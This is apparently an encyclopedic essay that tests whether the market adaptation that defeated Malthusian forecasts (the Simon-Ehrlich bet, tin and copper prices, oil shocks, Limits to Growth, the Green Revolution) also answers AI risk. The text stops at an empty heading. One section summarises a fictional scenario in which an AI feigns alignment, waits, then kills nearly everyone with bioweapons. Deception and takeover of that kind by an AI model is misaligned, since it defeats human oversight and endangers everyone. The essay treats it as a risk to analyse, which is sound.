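# Whether price signals, substitution and innovation defeat AI risk as they defeated Malthusian forecasts

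## The argument from failed scarcity forecasts, and what it needs to be true

A Malthusian forecast predicts that population or consumption will outrun food or resources and bring mass death or collapse. The English economist Thomas Robert Malthus made the original argument in 1798, and scientists revived it in the 1960s and 1970s. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve within a decade. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a book based on a computer simulation of the world economy, warned that industry would exhaust its raw materials and poison its surroundings within about a century. The mass starvation never came (Demsas 2026, *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*), and most metals and fuels have since become easier to get.

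Economists usually attribute the failure of Malthusian forecasts to the way people respond to scarcity. When something runs short, its price rises, which gives people a reason to find more of it, use less of it or invent an alternative. Some writers now expect a similar response to deal with the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). They argue that earlier generations also feared growth or technology would destroy them, and that human ingenuity proved them wrong. How reassuring this is depends on what made the earlier forecasts fail, and on whether a similar mechanism exists for AI.

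### Malthus and the cornucopian reply

Malthus argued that an unchecked population doubles every twenty-five years, while farmers can at best add the equivalent of the original harvest in each such period. After nine periods, or 225 years, the population would be 512 times its starting size and the food supply 10 times. No real population can outgrow its food by that much, so something must hold it back. Malthus pointed to hunger, disease and war, which raise deaths, and to late marriage, which lowers births. He thought a better harvest would bring only temporary relief, because with more food, people marry younger and more of their children live. The extra workers then push wages down and food prices up until the poor are back where they began.

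Malthus also described a feedback loop that included prices, but in his loop the adjustment comes mainly from changes in population. In the cornucopian argument, it comes mainly from changes in supply and technique, because scarcity leads people to develop new supplies, substitutes and inventions that more than offset it.

When demand for copper, for example, grows faster than mines can meet it, the price rises. Mining companies return to poor deposits and prospect for new ones. Stripping old wiring becomes profitable for scrap dealers, and manufacturers learn to use thinner wire. Some buyers switch to another material that does the same job, which economists call substitution. Engineers also look for inventions that save whatever has become expensive, which economists call induced innovation. Optical fibre was one of the replacements for copper cable in telephone networks. Once these responses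 are large enough, supply catches up with demand and the price falls again.

A price tells people that something is scarce and rewards them for responding. AIER, the American Institute for Economic Research, borrows a phrase from the economists Tyler Cowen and Alexander Tabarrok, who call prices "signals wrapped up in an incentive". A cable maker learns from the bill that copper has become scarce, without needing to know whether a strike or a worked-out mine is to blame, and the same bill makes it profitable to respond. The information can also exist without the incentive, since a person may know about a harm and gain nothing by reducing it.

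The best-known cornucopian was the American economist Julian Simon, who won a 1980 bet with Ehrlich on the price of metals. In *The State of Humanity* (1995), Simon argued that more people and higher incomes cause shortages and pollution in the short run, which prompt a search for solutions. A free society eventually finds them, he wrote, though many of the searchers fail and bear the losses themselves. He also made the stronger claim that people end up better off than if the shortage had never happened. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly says in its notice of the second edition of Simon's book *The Ultimate Resource* that prices end up lower than they were before the shortage. This happens because people keep using the inventions after the shortage ends, as they keep using optical fibre when copper gets cheap again.

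Underlying this is Simon's thesis that the "ultimate resource" is people, above all skilled and hopeful people who are free to act on their ideas. In a passage that the Cato Institute reprints, he grants that adding people causes short-run problems but replies that it also adds people to solve them. He cited prices as evidence, saying that every raw material had become cheaper over the long run, while the wages of a barber or a professor had risen in both India and the United States. If price measures scarcity, people were the one important resource that was getting scarcer.

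Simon attached conditions that his followers sometimes drop. The loop needs economic liberty, respect for property and rules that authorities enforce equally for all. He also limited the claim to "most relevant economic matters" and allowed that war or "some new pollution may finish us off". His own summary, "Short-run scarcity raises prices and pollution causes outcries", covers two mechanisms, a market one and a political one. A factory pays for its copper but pays nothing for the smoke that drifts over the next town. Economists call this an externality, a harm to people outside the transaction that the price leaves out. Until a court or a legislature acts on the neighbours' complaints, the factory owner has no financial reason to cut the smoke. It therefore matters a good deal which of the two mechanisms would have to address a given AI risk.

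### How writers carry the lesson to AI

The Indian columnist Swaminathan Aiyar is among the few who name the mechanism. In The Economic Times' *Why I am an Opt’AI’mist* (2025), he recalls the predictions of resource exhaustion and nuclear winter, the Simon-Ehrlich bet, and the early fears about genetic engineering, and credits "human ingenuity and market adaptation" with the good outcomes. He grants that AI brings new problems such as disinformation and misuse, but expects human creativity to cope.

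Of these examples, prices eased only resource scarcity. Nuclear winter, the theory that soot from burning cities would block the sun and ruin harvests, remains untested because nobody has fought a nuclear war, and prices did not prevent one. In genetic engineering, biologists paused some of their own experiments and agreed on safety rules at a conference in 1975. Ingenuity may have played a part in all of these cases, but it worked in quite different ways.

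Other optimists point to a mechanism inside the AI industry. Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* says that engineers make technology safe while they build it, because "If we didn't, nobody would use it." This is plausible when the victim is the customer. A company whose chatbot gives its users bad legal advice will lose those users. It is much less plausible when the victim is somebody else. A thief who uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers has no reason to stop using the model, and the hospital was never a customer the company could lose.

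The Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* gives a fuller list of pressures on private firms, namely liability, competition, reputation and market discipline. It warns that governments acting to prevent a catastrophe can relabel their failures as necessities and keep the evidence secret, so they face less correction than firms do. This is a serious argument against careless regulation, but an incomplete reason to trust the firms, because a lawsuit comes after the harm and requires a claimant who can still sue and a defendant who can still pay. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely more on the expectation that AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to adjust.

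Ben Landau-Taylor falls somewhere between these writers and those who only count failures. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), he goes through a century of predicted apocalypses, from the bombing of cities to global warming, and for scarcity and pollution he explains what happened. Industry could afford air scrubbers, waste incinerators and lined landfills, and "most wealthy countries mandated these improvements" in the 1970s, so half of his mechanism is regulation. He describes no comparable mechanism for AI, where he objects that forecasters leap from "possible in principle" to "happening soon".

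A larger group offers little beyond the list of failed forecasts. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) likens Ehrlich to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who argues that superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone. It says people "can innovate out of resource scarcity", but its argument about AI is different. It says that chess, where computers surpassed humans long ago, is a bounded game and a poor model of the real world, that extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns, and that nobody is close to building the system Yudkowsky fears. These are reasons to think the hazard will not arise, and none describes people adapting to it if it does. The claim that nobody is close is also dated. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), an essay on the website of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, says that in 2024 "we were dealing with chatbots"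 and in 2026 "we are proving the Riemann Hypothesis", a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a policy institute in Washington, calls AI "the latest in a series of panics". The earlier panics he lists include the population bomb, peak oil and a 1964 magazine announcement of an age of famine. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which he considers a real existential risk, and says governments reduced that risk by dismantling warheads. For AI, he describes a way of adapting only in employment, where automation destroys some jobs and creates more. Since he accepts that one of these alarms was real, readers need a way to tell whether AI is a false alarm, and more examples of failed forecasts will not provide it.

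The political scientist John Mueller draws a different lesson from failed forecasts. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) collects failed predictions about war and terrorism, such as Hans Morgenthau's statement in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear third world war. Mueller takes his lesson from a newspaper editorial that said, "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." This argument for deliberate restraint gives no reason to leave AI to the market, and some reason to ask who will decide. Mueller also makes the fair complaint that someone who gives AI a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within ten years can claim, if everyone is still alive at the end, to have been 90 percent right.

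### What a list of failures can prove

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has objected to this style of argument. He is a party to the dispute, having co-written the scenario *AI 2027*, in one ending of which AI exterminates humanity, but his objection does not depend on his views about AI. He points out that for every worry that came to nothing, somebody can name a danger that people took too lightly, such as tobacco or lead in petrol. Anyone using the rule "past alarms were false, so this one probably is" would have to show that false alarms outnumber neglected dangers, and he says nobody has counted them.

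Selecting only forecasts that failed weakens the argument further. A writer looking for ten failed prophecies of doom will find them as easily if AI is dangerous as if it is safe, because those prophecies failed either way. Finding them therefore isn't evidence for either hypothesis. A survey of all past alarms would be better evidence, but it could never include a prediction of human extinction that came true, because nobody would be alive to record it.

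The record of failure is still informative if the forecasts share a flaw, and the scarcity forecasts arguably did: they projected growth forward and gave too little weight to how people would respond. In *The Doom Franchise*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) compares today's AI forecasts to *The Limits to Growth*, since both extrapolate an exponential curve until everybody dies. If AI forecasters have also left out a real response, the old cases count against them, but that argument has to identify the response, and Recht names none. Part of his essay even suggests the opposite. He describes scenarios of AI doom as "design documents, not forecasts", plans that companies are already spending enormous sums to carry out. On this account, money flows towards building the thing that people fear, whereas in the copper story it flows towards whoever relieves the shortage.

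In *The Ultimate Resource*, Simon advised forecasters to begin by asking whether there is a convincing reason to expect the future to differ from the past. If there isn't, they should look for an explanation of the trend and project it forward, and they may do so even without a good explanation if the data are overwhelming. The first step is easy for copper, but it is the whole disagreement about AI, because people who worry about AI believe they have such a reason, which is that no earlier hazard could make plans. A cornucopian who follows Simon's rule has to answer that point before projecting anything. Despite the scorn in the Palladium essay, Landau-Taylor comes close to agreeing. He concedes that the failure of popular doom stories may have little bearing on the abstract case, and he wants each prediction judged on its technical merits.

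### The AI risks in question

"AI risk" covers dangers that work in quite different ways, and an adaptive response might handle one of them and do nothing for another.

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, and the harm comes from the system doing what that person wants. A criminal might have it search a bank's software for a way to break in, or a terrorist might ask it for help with a pathogen.

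Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. It presupposes a failure of alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a sceptic, retells the best-known fictional version, the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In his retelling (*Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, 2026), the AI waits until alignment looks solved, helps cure most diseases and end poverty, and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons once people have become an obstacle. Whatever the odds of such a disaster, it differs from a famine because conditions improve right up until it happens, so there is no warning like a rising price.

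*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half of whom gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Landau-Taylor objects that surveys of this type only collect guesses about an unprecedented event, however many people respond. The result is evidence that the worry is common in the field, but little evidence about whether it is correct.

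Gradual displacement could happen without malicious people or an AI rebellion. Employers find that AI does a job more cheaply than a person, then governments and armies find the same. Over the years people lose first wages and then influence, because fewer institutions depend on their work or consent. This case is awkward for the cornucopian argument because the harm comes from substitution, the same process that protected buyers from copper shortages. Here the scarce input being replaced is human labour, so the wages that Simon saw rising would fall.

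A follower of Simon can reply to all of these risks that, if minds are the ultimate resource, AI adds more minds to work on whatever problems it causes. This reply probably has considerable merit. But Simon was writing about people who benefit others by working for their own benefit, under rules that bind them all. The alignment problem is about whether AI systems fit that description, so Simon's follower cannot assume that they do.

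### Six conditions

The test below is this reference's own and draws on the economics in the sections that follow. It lists what must be true for adaptation, meaning the reduction of harm from a hazard that already exists, to defeat that hazard. Copper meets every condition, though nobody planned it. A law can sometimes supply a missing signal or reward, for instance by taxing smoke so that the factory pays for it. A hazard that fails the test may still turn out to be harmless, but the failed scarcity forecasts don't provide reassurance about it.

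1. *Signal*: the harm shows early as a cost to someone able to act, as when a cable maker gets a bigger bill for copper years before any mine runs out.
2. *Reward*: whoever reduces the harm gains by it, so a manufacturer who halves the copper in a cable keeps the saving, while a factory owner who filters smoke for the neighbours' sake only pays for the filter.
3. *Substitute*: a safer or more plentiful alternative exists or is within reach of invention, as glass fibre was for telephone cable.
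4. *Time*: the response outpaces the harm. A new mine that takes ten years to open helps in a shortage that builds over thirty years and is useless in one that arrives next month. *Contra Scott on SURA* describes a school of thought on which AI fails here, with security and political problems arriving much faster than society's infrastructure can adapt.
5. *Recovery*: people can survive their mistakes and try again, like a town that picks the wrong fuel, has one cold and expensive winter, and picks another.
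6. *Passivity*: the hazard does not work against the remedy. A vein of copper stays where it is when the geologists come looking, whereas a burglar studies the new lock.

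## Metals and oil: where prices did the work

The cornucopian argument is strongest for metals. Buyers pay for every tonne they use, price records go back more than a century, and in 1980 Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich bet on whether prices would rise or fall. Simon won, though partly for reasons that had little to do with human ingenuity. Oil after 1973 is a harder case for the argument, because the price jumped within months and inventors needed years to respond.

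### The bet

Ehrlich had said he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in the year 2000. Simon responded in *Social Science Quarterly* by offering to bet $10,000 that the prices of raw materials not controlled by governments would not rise in the long run. His opponent could choose the materials and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, accepted and chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and a period of ten years. Simon then cut the stake to $1,000, or $200 of each metal at September 1980 prices.

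The two sides agreed to price the same quantities again in September 1990 and correct for inflation, without anyone having to buy the metal. Simon would pay the difference if the basket had become more expensive, and Ehrlich's group would pay it if the basket had become cheaper. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) treats Simon's side of the bet as a short sale, a trade that pays off when an asset loses value. A short seller takes the larger risk, because a price can rise without limit but cannot fall below zero. The contract would also cancel the bet if the United States was at war when it fell due.

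All five metals got cheaper. According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), the inflation-adjusted prices of tin and tungsten fell by more than 60 percent, and the price of copper fell by between a fifth and a quarter. Nickel and chromium prices fell only slightly, and both metals would have cost more than in 1980 if the bet had ended a year earlier. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

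The prices of the five metals fell by an average of about 36 percent, the figure Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy give in HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight*. Our World in Data takes Ehrlich's cheque to mean that the basket lost 58 percent of its value, but the sum is consistent with the smaller fall if he paid in 1990 dollars. The loss was about $360 in 1980 dollars, and consumer prices had risen by nearly 60 percent by 1990.

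### Why tin and copper got cheaper

Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), an essay a friend of Ehrlich's wrote after his death that March, credits most of the fall in metal prices to technological advances, but the causes were more complicated for at least one metal, tin.

From 1956, under a series of agreements between producing and consuming countries, the International Tin Council managed the price of tin by adding to a stockpile when the price was low and selling from it when the price was high. Carlin's *Tin*, a chapter in the US Geological Survey's price history, describes how this ended. The recession of 1981–82 cut consumption sharply, and the Council held the price up by buying tin with borrowed money until it reached its credit limit late in 1985. The London Metal Exchange stopped trading tin for about three years, and the price dropped to around $4 a pound. Piper and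 Nokleberg, in *Historical Trends in U.S. Mineral Statistics for Selected Non-Ferrous Metals*, blame the Council's failed attempts at price control for the 1980s price peak, which they find had no connection with world production.

In Carlin's yearly prices, adjusted for inflation, tin had lost 46 percent of its 1980 value by 1985 and 71 percent by 1990. Most of the later drop came in the year after the crash. So roughly two-thirds of the decline happened while the Council was still spending heavily to prevent it.

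The end of the cartel is partial evidence for Simon. The starting price was artificially high, so its fall is little evidence of ingenuity. But the Council ran out of money for reasons that Simon would have recognised. High prices had paid for new mines in countries that never joined. Brazil, previously a marginal producer, opened rich deposits in the Amazon and by the end of the decade mined about a quarter of the world's tin. The Christian Science Monitor's *World Tin Producers Battle Glut* reported in 1990 that Brazil and China together produced around 40 percent of world output and had also stayed outside the successor cartel. Packaging firms meanwhile moved from tin to aluminium and plastic. Wellmer and Kürsten (1992) find that the agreements kept the real price up until 1985 but significantly reduced consumption.

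How much buyers turned away from tin is less clear. An American official told The Christian Science Monitor that demand had "constantly dropped" for ten years. But regional figures from UNIDO, the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, put world consumption at 175,000 tonnes in 1980 and about 188,000 in 1988, so it had recovered by then, although American consumption was 15 percent lower. Some buyers probably came back once tin was cheap, which is also how price signals should work.

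Tin was an odd choice for a bet about materials outside government control, and it accounts for about two-fifths of what Ehrlich lost. But he would still have lost the bet if tin had kept its full 1980 value, because the basket would have fallen by more than a fifth.

Copper prices followed the business cycle. Mining companies expanded their mines in the late 1970s because prices were high, and the new capacity was nearing its peak just as the 1981 recession began. The resulting glut lasted five years and at first shut down about a third of American mine production. By 1986 the inflation-adjusted price was half its 1980 level. Few companies invest in new mines at such prices, so supply ran short again from 1987, and by 1990 the price had recovered more than half of its fall. The price signal itself causes these swings, because companies decide to build mines based on today's price but sell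 the copper several years later, when their competitors' new mines have opened too.

Plunkert and Jones (1999) calculate in *Metal Prices in the United States Through 1998* that over the longer period from 1970 to 1997, the American price of copper rose 4.4 percent a year in nominal terms but fell 1.0 percent a year after inflation.

### Other decades and other yardsticks

In *Luck or skill*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) simulated the bet between Simon and Ehrlich for every starting year from 1900 to 1998. They put an equal sum into each of the five metals and calculated the basket's value ten years later, adjusted for consumer prices. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of these 99 bets, with an average gain of 12.8 percent. Over 25-year periods he would have won 59.5 percent. The decade he bet on was one of the fifteen worst for him. Kiel and colleagues conclude that Simon was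 lucky. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Betting Against Apocalyptic Thinking*, the historian Paul Sabin, who wrote a book about the bet, says much the same.

This is good evidence that one ten-year bet didn't settle the matter, but weaker evidence of growing scarcity. The 99 periods overlap so heavily that Ehrlich can win several in a row because of a single boom, and the data contain only about eleven separate decades. The series also stops in 2008, near the top of a boom driven by Chinese demand, and Ehrlich's best decade ends that year.

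Pooley and Tupy replied with data up to 2019 and a different method. They divided each metal's price by a blue-collar worker's hourly pay instead of correcting for inflation. The result, which they call a time price, is the number of hours of work needed to buy the metal. On that measure, Simon wins 54.2 percent of the ten-year bets. They then applied the war clause, removing the years of both world wars, Korea, Vietnam and the War on Terror. Simon wins 69.9 percent of the 73 remaining bets.

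The war clause was in the contract, but it strongly affects the result here. Counting the War on Terror as a war excludes years in the 2000s when metal prices soared because China was building cities. The use of time prices is a bigger issue. Between 1900 and 2019 the basket's dollar price rose about thirtyfold and hourly pay rose about 236-fold, so its time price fell by 87 percent. But consumer prices in general also rose about thirtyfold, so the metals hardly became cheaper relative to other goods, and nearly the whole gain came from higher wages. Higher wages matter for living standards, and Simon cared about them, but he bet on a different claim.

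Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data scored each metal separately, decade by decade, and found that Simon and Ehrlich would have split the wins about evenly. She thinks their bet was a poor test, since both men had theories about the long run and ten years of prices mostly reflect recessions and politics. Over more than a century, the inflation-adjusted prices of the five metals have fluctuated around a fairly steady level, while yearly output has grown 40-fold for copper and 250-fold for nickel. Steady prices fall short of Simon's prediction that each shortage would leave people better off than before. But miners could hardly have delivered that much metal at steady prices if the supply had been running out.

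### The bet that Simon refused

In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet, of $1,000 on each of fifteen trends they expected to continue for ten years. The list included higher temperatures, more carbon dioxide in the air, more sulphur dioxide over Asia, less rainforest, a smaller fish catch per person, more deaths from AIDS and a wider gap between rich and poor. Simon declined, comparing the offer to a bet on the state of the track at the Olympic Games rather than on the athletes' performances.

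Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021), in *Care to Wager Again*, found that Ehrlich and Schneider would have won eleven of the fifteen and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. On later data, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won nine and Simon three. AIDS deaths, for instance, rose as Ehrlich and Schneider predicted and then fell steeply. Desrochers and colleagues also tested the measures Simon had said he would prefer, such as life expectancy, food supply and fish consumption including farmed fish. He would have won on all of them except skin cancer. Life expectancy worldwide rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 72.6 in 2018. They conclude that events largely bore out Simon's optimism.

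In *Truth Serum*, the economist Bryan Caplan adds that a prospering world would produce some of the fifteen trends, since rich people burn hardly any firewood. His point holds for firewood but doesn't help with carbon dioxide, which nobody wants for its own sake and whose damage can build up for decades while people live longer every year.

Ehrlich distinguished between the two bets. According to the Legal Planet essay, he said that in 1980 he had not known enough economics to see how well markets push down commodity prices. He also came to think that the most valuable things nature provides are public goods, which people buy too little of because everyone benefits whether or not they pay. Clean air and a stable climate have no market price that could rise and attract inventors. The essay goes too far in saying that Ehrlich therefore won in many respects, because the bet he signed was about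 metals. But it correctly identifies the limit of Simon's evidence, and because Simon refused the second bet, the contest did not cover public goods.

### Where were the prices in *The Limits to Growth*?

Economists had started a similar dispute over *The Limits to Growth* several years before the bet. The book's computer model tracks about 150 quantities, chiefly population, food, industrial output, pollution and the stock of raw materials, and calculates each year's values from those of the year before. In nearly every run, growth overshoots some limit and collapses. In the baseline run of the 1992 sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, food production per person peaks in 1994 and falls by 40 percent over the next three decades, but the actual food supply per person has grown.

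The Yale economist William Nordhaus attacked the model's forerunner in *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973). Jay Forrester had built that earlier model using system dynamics, the method he founded and on which both models relied. Nordhaus objected that Forrester's world had no technical progress, no discoveries of new deposits, and no prices to move people from scarce materials to plentiful ones. His *Lethal Model 2* (1992) made much the same complaint about *Beyond the Limits*. The modellers had tried doubling the stock of resources or the yield of farmland, and the collapse still came, but later. Nordhaus thought this unsurprising, because a one-off increase in resources only postpones collapse if people never learn to do more with less.

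To show how much depends on this, Nordhaus built a small growth model that shares the pessimists' fixed land and dwindling resources, and then let technology improve. Output per person grows if technical progress exceeds the combined drag from crowding and depletion. With the population growing at 1 percent a year and resource use shrinking at 0.5 percent, the drag is

0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.25% a year,

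where 0.2 is the combined weight of land and resources in production and 0.1 is the weight of resources alone. Technical progress in rich countries has historically run at 1 to 2 percent a year. Slightly below the threshold, living standards in this model decline for ever, and slightly above it they rise for ever.

Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that Nordhaus had tested single relationships in isolation. For example, he had compared the link between living standards and births with real data, although food, crowding and pollution also affect births in the model. The *Limits* team held that their model already included the effect of prices. As the best ore runs out, the simulated economy puts a growing share of its capital into mining, as a high price would cause a real economy to do, so they saw no need to track the price separately.

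This reply answers about half of the complaint. People can respond to a high price by mining poorer ore, switching to another material, or inventing ways to need less. The last two were missing from the model or allowed only as one-off changes. That matters a lot in a forecast that covers about a century, because people have that long to switch.

Other defenders of the forecasts criticize economists' approach instead. According to an essay on Resilience, a sustainability website, economists' training leads them to expect gradual change, but real systems sometimes crash. Saeed (2005), in *Classical Economics on Limits to Growth*, complains that economists kept studying how fast to use up resources and at what price, and gave only passing attention to how much pollution the environment can absorb.

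Nordhaus concedes much of this second point. He writes that economists cannot promise that markets alone will solve environmental problems, and he works through a case in which they would not. Suppose factories release a pollutant in fixed proportion to their output, nature removes it slowly, and disaster follows if the accumulated stock passes a threshold. The highest sustainable output is then the threshold multiplied by the rate of removal and divided by the emissions per unit of output. Only inventions that reduce emissions per unit of output, not general progress, can raise that limit, so it matters what people invent as well as how much.

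### How easily one input replaces another

The calculation that gave 0.25 percent also depends on Nordhaus's assumption that the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1. This elasticity measures how easily one input replaces another. If copper becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to aluminium and manufacturers cut their ratio of copper to aluminium by about 20 percent, the elasticity is 2. If they cut it by only 5 percent, the elasticity is 0.5.

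A standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function, shows what is at stake:

Y = [a × R^r + (1 − a) × X^r]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output, R is the resource, X is all other inputs, a is the resource's initial share of spending on inputs, and σ is the elasticity. Suppose Y, R and X all start at 1, and a is 0.1, the share Nordhaus uses for natural resources. Suppose R then falls to one hundredth of its initial level while X stays the same.

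If the elasticity is 2, r is 0.5, and R^r is the square root of 0.01, or 0.1. The bracket is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 = 0.91, and squaring it gives an output of 0.83. If the elasticity is 0.5, r is −1, and R^r is 100. The bracket is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 = 10.9, and output is 1/10.9, or 0.09. If the elasticity is exactly 1 and X is 1, the formula reduces to R^0.1, or 0.63.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output left | Price of the resource, as a multiple of the old price | Resource's share of spending |
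|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | 9 | 1% |
| 1 | 63% | 63 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 84 | 92% |

If an economy loses 99 percent of a resource, its output falls by about a sixth when substitutes are good and by more than 90 percent when they are poor. With poor substitutes, the price signal is far stronger. The resource costs 84 times as much as before, so anyone who found more of it would make a fortune. But as Nordhaus writes, "A price system can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it." Extra labour and machinery hardly help, because with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even an unlimited supply of them could not lift output above 10 percent of its old level.

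The formula also explains why the two camps could look at the same economy and disagree. A resource that takes a tenth of spending looks unimportant, and it is if its elasticity of substitution is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, the share is small only because the resource is still abundant, and it grows towards 100 percent as the resource runs down. Nordhaus therefore calls the disagreement empirical, and settling it requires measuring how far people can substitute.

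### Oil after 1973

The effect of higher prices can be measured in the case of oil because its price rose suddenly. Arab producers cut off exports to the United States and other countries in October 1973, and the price of crude roughly quadrupled within a few months. The Iranian revolution brought a second jump in 1979.

At first people could do little except pay the higher price. A factory owner with an oil-fired boiler, or a commuter with a heavy car and a long drive, needs nearly as much fuel the month after a price rise as the month before. In *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021) fitted a production function of the type above to postwar American data and found a short-run elasticity close to zero between energy and the combination of labour and capital. At zero, an economy that loses a tenth of its energy loses a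 tenth of its output, because labour and capital cannot replace the lost energy.

Their estimates separate technical progress that saves energy from progress that saves labour and capital. Energy-saving progress had been slow before the oil shocks but sped up sharply when they arrived, while the other kind slowed. Firms apparently moved some of their research effort from saving labour and capital to saving energy. Over the long run, energy-saving inventions gave the economy much of the flexibility it had lacked in the short run. The elasticity that matters for a shortage therefore depends heavily on how long people have to respond.

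Patents show how quickly inventors respond to prices. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) measured how energy prices affected the share of American patents that went to energy-saving and new energy-supply technologies from 1970 to 1994. A 10 percent rise in energy prices increased energy patenting by about 0.6 percent in the first year and about 3.5 percent in the long run, with half of the adjustment taking a little under four years. On these figures, a permanent doubling of energy prices would raise energy patenting by about 4 percent in the first year and about 28 percent in the long run.

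Popp measured the influence of existing knowledge as well as price. He used patent citations to estimate how useful that knowledge was to later inventors, and found that this also had a strong effect. A high price makes people want an invention but doesn't supply the science behind it, and without that science a bigger reward will mostly fund failed attempts.

A patent still has to become a product, and the product has to replace what people already own. In *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1998) studied the air conditioners and gas water heaters on sale in the United States. They attribute between a quarter and a half of the efficiency gains over two decades to the rise in energy prices since 1973. A sizeable part of the rest would have happened anyway, and minimum efficiency standards also contributed. Manufacturers responded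 more strongly to prices once the government required labels showing how much energy each model used. Before that, shoppers paid the energy bills but could not see in the shop which model would reduce them.

### Which conditions held

Tin, like copper, met the signal, reward and substitute conditions, because packaging firms paid for the metal themselves and could switch to aluminium or plastic. For oil, US price controls on domestic production weakened the signal until 1981. Power companies could substitute coal or nuclear power for oil, while drivers mostly had to wait for more efficient cars.

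Mistakes in these markets were also recoverable. Thousands of tin miners lost their jobs, and the oil shocks helped cause severe recessions, but buyers and producers who had guessed wrong could try something else the following year.

The Tin Council and the oil exporters were exceptions to this passivity, because they were trying to keep prices up and could change their plans. But high prices also made it profitable for outsiders to compete with them. The tin agreements lasted 29 years before that competition, together with the recession, exhausted the Council's credit. The oil exporters had more success, but their price also collapsed in 1986, after a decade in which other countries drilled in places such as the North Sea and Alaska and consumers learned to use less.

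Having enough time is the condition these cases meet least well. The 1973 embargo raised oil prices within months, and the recession that followed came well before most of the inventions. Even with a strong price signal and a direct reward, half of inventors' response took about four years, and more efficient appliances took two decades to reach the shops in full. Both are very slow compared with recent AI progress.

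## Food: why the predicted famines did not come

Inventors took years to respond to the oil shocks, and in the meantime people lost money and jobs. A similar delay in food production could have killed people, as Paul Ehrlich expected. In *The Population Bomb*, he forecast that hundreds of millions would die "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now" and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate.

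Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* compares this passage with later figures. The death rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, while the population grew from 3.5 billion to 8.3 billion. Calories per person rose by more than a third. The share of people in developing countries who were undernourished fell from 37 percent around 1970 to 8.2 percent in 2024. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere still killed perhaps a few million people in the decade Ehrlich's forecast covered. War and government decisions played a large part in most of them, as they had in the much bigger Chinese famine of 1959–61.

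*Population decline* (2024), an article on falling birth rates, notes that Ehrlich predicted in 1971 that by 2000 Britain would be a group of impoverished islands with 70 million hungry people. The article attributes his error largely to a technical revolution in agriculture. Whether that revolution supports the cornucopian argument depends on who started it and whether they were responding to prices.

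### How a shorter plant yields more

Traditional wheat and rice have long, weak stalks. If a farmer fertilises them heavily, the heads of grain become too heavy and the plants fall over before the harvest. From the 1950s, breeders crossed these varieties with semi-dwarf plants, which have short, stiff stalks. A semi-dwarf plant puts more of its energy into grain and less into stalk and leaves (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, *Two Blades of Grass*, 2021). It also stays upright under a heavy head, so the farmer can use far more fertiliser. The spread of these and other high-yielding varieties became known as the Green Revolution.

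In *The Green Revolution*, Hayami and Ruttan (1984) note that the new rice responded poorly to fertiliser without a reliable water supply. Most early adopters therefore had irrigation. Fertiliser also made weeds grow faster, and they shaded the short plants. Norman Borlaug, the American scientist who led the wheat research, said of the Green Revolution in his Nobel Prize speech that chemical fertiliser was "the fuel that has powered its forward thrust" (quoted in Butterflies and Wheels' *Green Myth vs. the Green Revolution*).

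Even with water and fertiliser, the first seeds suited only some places. According to *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century* (Evenson and Gollin, 2001), farmers would have planted the first generation of semi-dwarf rice on only about 35 percent of India's rice land. Later generations, bred to resist local pests and diseases, raised the share to more than 80 percent. Breeders must keep developing new varieties because pests and diseases evolve to overcome this resistance.

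### Who paid, and when

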